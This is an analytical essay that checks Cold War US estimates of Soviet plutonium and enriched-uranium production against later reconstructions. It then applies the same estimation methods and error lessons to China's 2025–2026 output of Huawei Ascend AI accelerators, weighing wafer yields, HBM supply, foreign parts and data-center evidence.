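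The analysts' total was too high, but not because they had counted reactors that did not exist. They named only Kyshtym and Tomsk as sites with plutonium reactors and separation plants, although US intelligence had identified Krasnoyarsk-26 by 1965. By Diakov's figures, the two named sites had made only 29 tonnes by mid-1971, a little over half the analysts' total, and Krasnoyarsk-26 had made another 12. Either the analysts greatly overestimated the power of the reactors at Kyshtym and Tomsk, or they had a measurement that covered the whole country. A krypton-85 measurement would fit the description "reasonably direct", but they did not name their method in the released text.

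Some of the gap could come from errors in the reconstruction. Diakov was unsure when engineers raised each reactor's power, which makes his total uncertain by 5 tonnes either way. Most of those increases had happened by the late 1960s, so nearly all of that uncertainty applies to his 1971 figure, and it is a much larger share of that figure than of his final 145 tonnes. At the top of its margin, the 1971 figure just reaches the bottom of the US range.

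The 1986 krypton estimate also points to a somewhat higher figure. With its later conversion factor, it gives an upper limit of about 114 tonnes by the end of 1983, with a range of 95 to 133. Diakov's tables reach 93.5 tonnes by then, or about 98 with the tritium reactors included, which is just inside the range. Since the krypton figure is only an upper limit, it is weak evidence that Diakov is too low. The 1971 estimate was most likely too high by between a tenth and two fifths.

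### A running total for enriched uranium

Podvig gives the capacity of each enrichment plant at various dates. The simplest way to estimate how much separative work the plants had done by any year is to assume that capacity grew steadily between those dates.

By mid-1961 the enrichment plants at Tomsk, Verkh-Neivinsk and Angarsk had done about 13.2 million SWU, enough for 66 tonnes of HEU at 200 SWU per kilogram. Tomsk opened in July 1953 and reached 1.3 million SWU a year in 1961, so it averaged 0.65 million a year over eight years and did 5.2 million in all. Verkh-Neivinsk had done about 2 million by the end of 1957. Its capacity then rose from 0.9 million a year to about 1.6 million by mid-1961, which adds 4.4 million (an average of 1.25 million a year for 3.5 years). Angarsk started in October 1957 and was working up to 1.3 million a year in 1963, so it had done about 1.6 million by mid-1961.

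The same procedure gives the later totals, in millions of SWU:

| Plant | To mid-1961 | To mid-1966 | To mid-1971 | To mid-1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neivinsk | 6.4 | 16.0 | 33.7 | 69.1 |
| Tomsk | 5.2 | 11.7 | 18.2 | 26.1 |
| Angarsk | 1.6 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| Krasnoyarsk-45 | 0 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 28.3 |
| **Total** | **13.2** | **38.3** | **85.4** | **156.5** |
| **HEU at 200 SWU per kilogram** | **66 t** | **192 t** | **427 t** | **783 t** |

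This method gives about 390 million SWU through the end of 1987, close to Podvig's total of 400 million. The straight lines are therefore a reasonable approximation of his history, but the agreement does not show that his history is right.

The early totals are less certain than the later ones, because they depend heavily on when each building opened. If every expansion happened a year earlier or later than assumed, the HEU total would change by a year's output, which was 19 tonnes in 1961 and about 80 tonnes in 1976. The main table uses these amounts as margins.

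The totals also assume that the plants made only weapon-grade uranium, although some of the enrichment work went into fuel for submarines and power stations. The US production figures for 1966 to 1976 included material for reactors too, so they are roughly comparable with these totals. A smaller difference is that the 1971 estimate was for uranium enriched to 93 percent instead of 90, which takes about 3 or 4 percent more work per kilogram.

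### Enriched uranium to 1966

The 1961 estimate had the right number of diffusion plants. According to *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, analysts had identified two, thought there was probably a third near Lake Baikal, and did not believe any other large one was operating. The third plant was Angarsk, and Krasnoyarsk-45 did not open until October 1962.

The analysts' estimate of 76 tonnes of enriched uranium by mid-1961 was about 15 percent above the reconstruction of 66 tonnes. The reconstruction has a margin of 19 tonnes, so the estimate could easily have been right. Using Podvig's figure of 211 SWU per kilogram instead of 200 lowers the reconstruction to 63 tonnes and makes the estimate look about 20 percent too high. Either way, the estimate was good, given that the analysts had never seen the Soviet machines.

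The forecast of 285 tonnes by mid-1966 was clearly too high. The reconstruction gives 192 tonnes, and would give only 226 if every expansion had come a year early. The analysts expected the Soviets to add 209 tonnes in five years, but the plants did enough enrichment work for only about 126, even counting the first centrifuges. The analysts overlooked centrifuges, but they overestimated diffusion by so much that the forecast was still too high.

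By 1971 the agencies had corrected most of this error. They estimated production through mid-1966 at 210 tonnes, within a range of 140 to 300. The new estimate was 75 tonnes less than the old forecast and about 9 percent more than the reconstruction.

In the *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet policy for 1958 to 1963, published by the U.S. State Department, intelligence agencies thought the Soviets probably had enough nuclear weapons for a major attack by their long-range forces, but not enough fissile material to supply air defense and tactical forces on a large scale as well. They expected the shortage to ease from 1959 to 1963. This judgment can be checked without an official figure for how many tons of fissile material the Soviets produced.

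The reconstructions support them. By the end of 1958, the Soviet Union had made about 3.8 tonnes of plutonium and had done enough enrichment for about 28 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The plutonium was enough for fewer than 1,000 warheads at 4 kilograms each, while the long-range air force alone had an estimated 1,450 bombers. By the end of 1963, plutonium production had reached about 12 tonnes.

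### Enriched uranium after 1966

For mid-1971, the analysts gave a middle figure of 360 tonnes and said production was probably between 240 and 550 tonnes. They thought the true amount was probably near the middle figure or somewhat above it. The reconstructed figure is 427 tonnes, about 19% above the middle figure and consistent with that judgment.

The annual figures look much less accurate than the cumulative total. The middle estimates rise by 30 tonnes every year from 1966 to 1971. According to the reconstruction, Soviet plants could produce about 34 tonnes a year in mid-1966, which is close to that figure, and about 63 tonnes a year by mid-1971. The cumulative total was still fairly accurate only because the plants had not been running at the higher rate for long.

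Centrifuges account for most of the gap. They had produced about 16 million SWU by mid-1971, and without them the reconstruction falls from 427 tonnes to about 350. That is close to the analysts' estimate of 360, as expected if the analysts had estimated diffusion well and left centrifuges out. But the match could be a coincidence, because the conversion factor and the capacity dates are uncertain.

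US analysts wrote in 1971 that the available evidence could be read as "consistent with substitution of gas centrifuge equipment in the older gaseous diffusion buildings". They therefore already suspected the change about four years after Verkh-Neivinsk began replacing its diffusion machines, even if they had not yet concluded that it was happening.

But they did not recognize how much it would add to production. They thought the Soviets had shifted their focus from making more uranium-235 to making it more cheaply, and had probably taken some older diffusion buildings out of service. They were right about the buildings, but total Soviet enrichment capacity had grown by more than 80 percent in the previous five years.

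Outside estimates made just before 1993, of 500 to 600 tonnes, were off by more, in the same direction. The CIA's middle forecast was that the Soviets would reach 510 tonnes as early as 1976. The outside figure is also close to the 570 tonnes that diffusion alone could have produced by the end of 1987. The surprise at Mikhailov's 1993 statement reflects what was publicly known, and official analysts may have had a much better total by the 1990s.

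### How the forecasts did

Cumulative totals make a forecast look better than it is, because most of the material already exists when the analyst writes. Comparing only the expected growth removes that advantage:

| Forecast | Expected growth | Reconstructed growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power, 1952–53 to 1957 | 1,200 MW | 2,130 MW | 0.56 |
| HEU, mid-1961 to mid-1966 | 209 t | 126 t | 1.66 |
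| Plutonium equivalent, mid-1971 to mid-1976 | 30 t | 22 t | 1.4 |
| HEU, mid-1971 to mid-1976 | 150 t | 356 t | 0.42 |

All four forecasts of growth were off by at least about 40 percent. Two were too high and two were too low, so the analysts did not consistently overestimate or underestimate Soviet production.

The plutonium forecast was wrong mainly because the analysts had overestimated how much existing reactors were producing. For the low case, they assumed that those reactors would continue at the same rate. For the high case, they added new reactors making 750 kilograms a year from early 1972, but Diakov lists no new plutonium reactor after 1966. They said they had considerably less confidence in this forecast than in their estimates of past production, but the range for 1976 is no wider in proportion than the one for 1971, at about 13 percent either side of the middle.

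US analysts argued that changes at the plants were unlikely to affect cumulative production of highly enriched uranium much within five years, because the Soviets had already made so much and would have to stop machines for long periods to replace them. The argument made sense for diffusion plants of a fixed size, but the Soviets added enough capacity to make 356 tonnes in those five years, more than 80 percent of what they had made in the previous 22.

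The HEU forecast included the reconstructed figure only because its range was so wide. The analysts had "reasonable confidence" in a range that reached 800 tonnes by mid-1976, and the reconstructed figure is 783 tonnes. They were more confident about plutonium, yet the reconstructed figure for 1976 is well below the bottom of their range. They understood that the uranium evidence was poor and allowed for it, but they trusted the plutonium evidence too much.

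### US production as a control

US production offers a test of how accurate this kind of outside estimate can be, because the government later published its own figure. Outsiders usually estimated that the United States had produced about 700 tonnes of HEU. In 1994 the US government announced a figure of 994 tonnes, so at first sight the estimate was about 30 percent too low.

Much of that gap comes from definitions. Von Hippel (2011) explains in *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production* that US plants fed some of their HEU back into the enrichment process. The government's full accounting, released in 2006, shows net production of about 850 tonnes, containing 750 tonnes of uranium-235. If the outside figure of 700 tonnes meant uranium enriched to about 93 percent, it contained about 650 tonnes of uranium-235, and the error shrinks to 13 percent. The net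 total also includes 164 tonnes made for naval reactors, which someone interested only in weapons might have left out.

The underlying method works well with good data. The US government published figures for its annual separative work in the 1970s and early 1980s, and von Hippel found that these figures matched the declared HEU reasonably well for the years up to about 1964, when the plants began making large amounts of fuel for power stations. The uranium accounts also balance to within 2 percent. The government bought natural uranium containing about 1,800 tonnes of uranium-235 and had about 305 tonnes of that left at the end of the Cold War, so it had used about 1,495 tonnes. The declared plutonium and HEU would have required about 1,469 tonnes.

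Analysts could not draw up such a balance for the Soviet Union. In 1971, they believed the Soviets had obtained 295,000 tonnes of uranium since 1946 but had needed only 100,000 to 140,000 tonnes to make their plutonium and HEU. More than half the supply was presumably in storage, so the Soviets could have made twice as much fissile material without running short. The supply figure was also uncertain, because analysts could not always tell whether defectors from Eastern Europe were reporting tonnes of uranium or tonnes of uranium oxide, which is only about 85 percent uranium.

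US reactors show how much tritium production can distort an estimate of plutonium production. The early reactors at Hanford made about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, close to the 0.87 that a later simulation predicts. The reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina made only about 0.57 grams, mainly because they used many of their neutrons to make tritium. A Soviet analyst who knew the exact heat output of Savannah River but assumed it made only plutonium would have overestimated its plutonium production by almost 60 percent. US analysts avoided this error in their totals because they counted plutonium and tritium together.

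### Where deletions prevent a verdict

The CIA acknowledged in *Listing Declassified National Estimates* (1996) that it had declassified the listed documents only in part and had deleted portions of most released pages. These deletions matter most for highly enriched uranium (HEU).

The contents page of the 1971 estimate lists two methods for uranium-235, one based on electric power and efficiency, and a "tails method" that presumably started from the depleted uranium left by the plants. The CIA removed almost everything the analysts wrote about both methods, along with the basis for their forecast, so readers cannot tell whether the two methods agreed, what efficiency the analysts assumed, or whether their high figure of 550 tonnes allowed for centrifuges. The middle figure was close to the reconstruction, but the reasoning behind it could still have been wrong.

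The largest gap for plutonium is around 1961, though the summary of that year's estimate gives no totals. Diakov's tables put Soviet production at 7.2 tonnes by mid-1961. About 1.1 tonnes of that, or 15 percent, came from Krasnoyarsk-26, which US analysts had not yet identified as a plutonium site. An estimate based only on known reactors should have been too low by about that much, unless the analysts overestimated the power of those reactors. The archive summary of the 1969 document, *Soviet Nuclear Program*, also gives no tonnages. It reports only that plutonium capacity might rise or fall with military needs and with the supply from other reactors.

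The last official tonnages that can be compared with the reconstructions are from the forecast for mid-1976. In the reconstructions, about 60 percent of the separative work and more than half of the plutonium for weapons came after that date. How well US agencies followed Soviet production in the last 15 years of the Cold War is still unknown.

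## How China's AI accelerator output is estimated

Chinese companies publish little about how many AI accelerators they make. Cambricon, one of the smaller designers, gave its production and sales in its 2025 annual report, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Outsiders have to estimate how many Ascend accelerators Huawei makes. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power China produces, so estimates of Chinese output are mostly estimates of Huawei's. For 2025, they range from 200,000 to 805,000 accelerators.

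### From wafers to accelerators

An accelerator begins as a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimeters across, on which a factory prints dozens of identical processor chips. Most of Huawei's Chinese-made ones come from SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. A packaging company then mounts the working chips beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. An analyst can estimate how many accelerators the processor chips allow:

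accelerators = wafers started × share used for accelerators × chips per wafer × yield ÷ processor chips per accelerator

Some accelerators fail during assembly, so analysts often multiply by a packaging yield as well. They then check whether there is enough memory:

accelerators = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

Output is the lower of the two results.

The size of the processor chip matters twice. Fewer large chips fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimeter, the yield of a chip with area A is:

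yield = e^(−D × A)

In an example from Epoch AI, if a phone chip of 137 square millimeters has a yield of 70 percent, a chip of 800 square millimeters made the same way would have a yield of 12 percent.

### A worked example: the Ascend 950DT

The 950DT is the version of Huawei's 2026 flagship that uses HBM. Another version, the 950PR, has the same processor chips but slower memory.

The wafer figure below comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They thought SMIC could make more than a million Ascend processor chips with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, and their baseline scenario needed at most 20,000 wafers a month. The 10 percent share used here is a round number between those two.

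| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 | 60,000 wafers a month | Patel and colleagues, who call it conservative |
| Share used for the 950 | 10 percent | Illustrative |
| Chips per wafer | 143 | Calculated from a chip size of about 400 mm² (Epoch AI) |
| Yield | 35 percent | Calculated from the phone-chip example |
| Processor chips per accelerator | 2 | Epoch AI |
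| Packaging yield | 80 percent | Epoch AI's assumption for older Ascends |

With these inputs, SMIC would start 72,000 wafers a year for the 950 and get about 3.6 million working processor chips, enough for 1.44 million accelerators. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough HBM for only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. Of these, 240,000 would use memory from two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and XMC, and 80,000 would use smuggled memory.

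| Change to the inputs | Accelerators the processor chips allow | 950DT output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 million | 320,000 |
| Yield or wafer share halved | 0.72 million | 320,000 |
| Yield or wafer share doubled | 2.88 million | 320,000 |
| Yield and wafer share both halved | 0.36 million | 320,000 |
| HBM halved | 1.44 million | 160,000 |
| HBM doubled | 1.44 million | 640,000 |

Memory supply limits the number of 950DTs Huawei can make, so halving or doubling the yield or the wafer share doesn't change that number. Huawei could get the processor chips for 320,000 950DTs from about 1,300 wafers a month, a little over 2 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity.

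Yield matters more for the combined output of the two versions, because the 950PR doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which brings the total for both versions to 1.07 million. The processor chips in the example are enough for that, but wouldn't be if either the yield or the wafer share were halved.

The yield figure is a guess, since Epoch AI assumed the 70 percent for the phone chip. TechNode (2025) reports that the investment bank Mizuho put the yield of an older Ascend, the 910C, at around 30 percent. The 910C's processor chips, at 665 square millimeters, are much larger than the 950's, so the same defect rate would give the 950 a yield of about 48 percent. At that yield, there would be enough processor chips for almost 2 million accelerators.

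The HBM figure matters more and depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT goes from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It also assumes a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. If Epoch AI had applied the year-end rate to the whole year and ignored the delay, its estimate for accelerators with Chinese HBM would have been four times as high.

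### The published estimates

The lowest estimate for 2025 came from the US government. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). When a member of Congress asked whether 200,000 was the government's formal figure, Kessler answered that Huawei's capacity would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

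Others had already published much higher figures. Mizuho had forecast 700,000 in May, and the Wall Street Journal had reported 800,000, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void*.

In September, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* and KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* both relay that report. Three months later, McGuire worked out a middle and a high scenario in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

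| Source | Date | Method | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, in XPU.pub | Before mid-2025 | Press report | 800,000 | – |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | May 2025 | Analyst's forecast | 700,000 | – |
| Kessler, in Wccftech | June 2025 | Government assessment of capacity | 200,000 or fewer | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Wafers, stockpiles and HBM supply | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs with Chinese HBM |
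| Huawei's plans, in IEEE ComSoc | September 2025 | People familiar with the plans | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs |
| McGuire, middle scenario | December 2025 | High end of what McGuire took to be the public range | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high scenario | December 2025 | Middle scenario doubled | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Memory supply, source by source, for 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

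Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates to get its Huawei volumes, according to the methodology for its chip sales data. Its estimate of 800,000 for 2025 is therefore weak confirmation of SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate itself, by asking what memory each model could use:

| Model | Memory | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
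| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 | 280,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, freed by smuggling in 2025 | 150,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** |

Epoch AI points out that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. But half of Epoch's total is the 950PR, and that figure comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship, so the two totals could agree even if Huawei ships fewer chips than it planned.

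### Processor chips from Taiwan

Much of the disagreement about China's 2025 output comes from parts made outside China. US export controls were supposed to stop foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei used shell companies to order them from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend processor chips this way. SemiAnalysis calculated in an earlier article that these chips would be enough for 800,000 of the older 910B, which uses one chip, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Government officials gave a lower figure to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another US think tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, the officials said that TSMC had made more than 2 million chips, enough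 for 1 million 910Cs.

Either stock could have covered a large part of Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those accelerators contain roughly 2 million processor chips. A stock of 2.9 million chips would have been enough for all of the accelerators, even if a fifth of the chips were lost in packaging.

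An analyst who looked only at SMIC's factories could therefore have badly underestimated how many Ascends Huawei would finish in 2025. This may explain part of the gap between Kessler's figure and the others, if the Commerce Department was counting only accelerators with Chinese-made processor chips. Equally, an exact count of finished Ascends for those years would not have shown how many processor chips SMIC could make.

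A teardown of the 910C, cited by Epoch AI, provides some physical evidence for the foreign parts. It found processor chips from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Stockpiled memory

The US government announced export controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month, and that China had obtained 13 million in total. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

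To estimate how much was left for 2026, Epoch AI subtracted what Huawei had already used:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes | 208 million gigabytes |
| Huawei's assumed share, 80 percent | 166.4 million |
| Used in late 2024 and 2025, including packaging losses | 121.6 million |
| Left for 2026 | 44.8 million |
| 910Cs this allows, at 128 gigabytes each and 80 percent packaging yield | 280,000 |

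This is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in either one changes it a lot. If Huawei had received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 910Cs, and with 90 percent, enough for 410,000.

The figures for smuggling are weaker still. Epoch AI based its estimate on the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied restricted HBM to China. It treated any revenue above their normal level as coming from smuggling, converted it to memory at $15 a gigabyte and assumed that Huawei got 80 percent. It calls the result "highly speculative". Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that this route had closed, though others might exist.

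### What analysts count

Press reports often use "chip" for both a processor chip and a finished accelerator. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei might make up to 1.6 million processor chips across the Ascend range in 2026. The same plan included 600,000 of the 910C accelerator, which would use two processor chips each, or 1.2 million in total, leaving 400,000 for other Ascend accelerators. Counting the 1.6 million as accelerators could overstate Huawei's planned output by up to a factor of two.

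Specialists can run into the same problem. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to have 1.5 million processor chips in 2025. In SemiAnalysis's own article, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs". If they meant accelerators, those would need about 2.5 million processor chips.

The number of processor chips in one accelerator can be unclear. A news report reposted on the forum SemiWiki lists four chips in the 950DT, while Epoch AI counts two. Both counts could be right, because a purported photograph of the 950PR shows two large processor chips and what look like smaller input/output chips. If so, an analyst who divided the supply of large chips by four would estimate half the true number of accelerators.

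The number of accelerators also doesn't show how powerful they are. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends would have the computing power of only 880,000 units of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022.

Analysts disagree about SMIC's yields as well. McGuire thought SMIC might have made few or none of the processor chips in the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues also described SMIC's yields as poor, but expected it to have more than enough capacity by the end of 2025. This disagreement affects how quickly Huawei could expand if it obtained more HBM, but it matters less for output in 2026, when memory was the tighter limit.

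### Counting from a data center

Another way to estimate output is to look for the accelerators after Huawei has installed them. Cottier and Bye (2026) tried this for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove. From that they estimated the electric power available to the computers inside, much as analysts had once used cooling towers to estimate the heat from the reactors at Tomsk.

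The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI accelerators. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. In some images, the fans on the cooling towers had colored "ghosts", which showed that the fans were turning, and one tower had what looked like water vapor above it. From such signs, Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026.

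Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page in its data center directory, puts the power of those three buildings at 170 megawatts, after adjusting for a report that 76 percent of racks in the area were in use. Cottier and Bye estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or about 1,500 watts per chip, including power for the rest of the server.

The estimate of the site's computing power is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a wide 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If all the accelerators were 910Cs, the interval implies about 47,000 to 186,000 of them.

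Cottier and Bye then compared the result with Epoch AI's sales data, in which Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used about 11 percent of them, a share Cottier and Bye consider plausible. The check is useful but not independent, because they had used the same sales data to decide which models were in the buildings. One site also can't be used to work out how many accelerators are elsewhere.

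It does make Kessler's figure harder to believe. The 105,000 910Cs at Horinger would be more than half of the 200,000 Ascends that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, although some may have been made in 2024 or early 2026. Cottier and Bye also think another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, probably has at least as much computing power.

### How the earlier estimates have fared

Kessler's estimate for 2025 now looks much too low. Three months after his testimony, Patel and colleagues called a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark", and the evidence of foreign parts supports their criticism.

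McGuire's high scenario has held up better than his middle one. He described 800,000 accelerators in 2025 as twice the highest public estimate, but Mizuho, the Wall Street Journal and SemiAnalysis had all published figures of 700,000 or more by then. He also gave SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000, but the similar range in the article by Patel and colleagues, 250,000 to 300,000, is for 2026 and covers only accelerators with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now 800,000, and its estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two scenarios.

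If Epoch AI is right, SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was too low. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends without more foreign HBM. It had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for the leading AI models. Huawei used slower memory in the 950PR, which it designed for a stage of running AI models that depends less on memory speed. The two groups roughly agree about the number of accelerators with Chinese HBM, at 250,000 to 300,000 for SemiAnalysis and 240,000 for Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's figure requires only about half as many HBM stacks, because the 950DT uses four instead of eight.

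Even Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators may be too high, because they would need almost a million Chinese HBM stacks. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Either CXMT and XMC made more HBM than outsiders could see, or some of it came from elsewhere, or Huawei finished fewer 950DTs than estimated.

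Huawei's plans for the 950DT have also been hard to establish. The report on SemiWiki gave a production goal of about 100,000. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) reported that the AI company DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 at a data center in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depended on Huawei's output. That month Huawei acknowledged that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In December it asked prospective buyers of a later model, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). If they do, analysts will have to count the memory customers can obtain as well as Huawei's own supply.

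## Which Soviet-era errors apply to chip estimates

Analysts estimate China's accelerator output by the same basic method they used for Soviet plutonium and enriched uranium. They start with something they can observe, such as a factory or an imported machine, and multiply it by ratios that they mostly have to assume. Several Cold War errors came from such ratios and could easily happen again. Others are less likely to recur because chips, unlike plutonium, are commercial products.

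### Unknown yields

Estimating a chip factory's yield is most like estimating a diffusion plant's efficiency. In 1965 US analysts thought they knew how much electricity Soviet diffusion plants used, but not how much separative work the plants did with it. Analysts today have fair estimates of how many wafers SMIC can start, but not of how many chips on each wafer work. Factories with yields of 20 percent and 60 percent look the same from above and use about as much electricity and silicon.

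The comparison with uranium enrichment holds, but chip estimates depend on a second unknown besides yield, the share of wafers used for AI chips. A diffusion plant only enriched uranium, while SMIC also makes phone processors on its advanced lines. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor chips a year if it made nothing else, so the share of wafers matters as much as the yield.

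A public figure helps narrow the estimate of that share. In October 2026 Huawei announced that it had shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If each product had one chip of 137 square millimeters and 70 percent of the chips worked, production took about 310,000 wafers, or nearly 9,000 a month over three years. At a 35 percent yield, it took about 17,000 a month. SMIC's advanced capacity was about 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so either way it had plenty left for accelerators.

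Yield also varies between products. Epoch AI thinks Huawei gave the 950 smaller processor chips than the 910C mainly to get more working chips from each wafer. An analyst who applied the 910C's yield to the 950 would therefore probably underestimate output.

Misjudging production time can cause errors too. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to final packaging, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If SMIC's capacity grows by a third each year, an analyst who assumes three months will overestimate the number of finished chips by about 13 percent.

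### New processes in old buildings

Centrifuges made electricity a bad guide to Soviet enrichment, and Soviet engineers installed many of them in halls that analysts already knew. Several changes in China could make today's measures misleading in a similar way:

| Change | Likely error if analysts miss it |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | Too few accelerators |
| Denser circuits from the same factories | Too little computing power |
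| Circuits stacked in layers | Too many accelerators, with too little power each |
| Chinese-made lithography machines | Too little factory capacity |
| Huawei's own factories | Too little factory capacity |

The change in memory has already happened. An estimate of Huawei's 2026 output based only on HBM would miss the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total. The 950PR's memory is slower, though, transferring 1.6 terabytes a second compared with 4 for the 950DT's.

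SMIC has also moved to a denser process, N+3. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee 2026) describes a teardown of a phone processor that confirmed the progress in density. Epoch AI expects the next process, N+4, to fit about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Missing that improvement would be a modest error compared with missing Soviet centrifuges.

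Stacking could have a larger effect. Huawei's version, LogicFolding, puts layers of circuits on top of each other. In July, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* that Huawei planned to use it first in a phone processor. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030. A chip with two layers needs about twice as much silicon. If Huawei joined the layers before testing them, their yields would also be multiplied together, so two layers with yields of 50 percent each would give a combined yield of 25 percent. The same wafers would then produce a quarter as many working chips as they would with single-layer chips, though each would be more powerful.

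Chinese lithography machines would weaken a different measure. These machines print circuit patterns on wafers with light, and China has bought nearly all its advanced ones from ASML, a Dutch company. The most capable machines ASML can still sell there are immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company was leading mass production of a Chinese version. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the target at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, so a year's output of five would add about 3 percent to that total.

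Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer patterns, are further off. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt light source for one, but *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it is three to five years from mass production.

Huawei's own factories are a more immediate concern. Patel and colleagues note that US export controls don't cover all of them, and Tom's Hardware reports that they could eventually produce more than comparable lines at SMIC. Analysts are unlikely to miss these factories altogether, because satellites can show the buildings. They are more likely to face the problem US intelligence had at Krasnoyarsk-26, where it knew about the construction for years before it could be confident of its purpose.

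### Assuming that factories must be profitable

Mirror-imaging here would mean assuming that Chinese factories stop making a chip when yields are too low for a commercial factory. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) comes close to this. After taking apart a Kirin 9030, the company concluded in March that the N+3 process would not be viable for data center chips, because they are much larger than phone chips and too few would work. It acknowledged that China might continue anyway to "bring out the national pride".

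Epoch AI reports that Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR on N+3 in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights may still be right that the yields are poor. But poor yields did not stop production, and smaller processor chips made the problem less severe.

Even a company that cares about profit might accept very low yields for accelerators. A wafer holds about 143 of the 950's processor chips. If only 10 percent worked, that would be 14 chips, enough for seven accelerators. Epoch AI considers $20,000 a reasonable price for a 950DT, so the seven would sell for about $140,000 before packaging losses. Memory and packaging costs would use up part of that, but a wafer of phone chips with the same yield would bring in far less.

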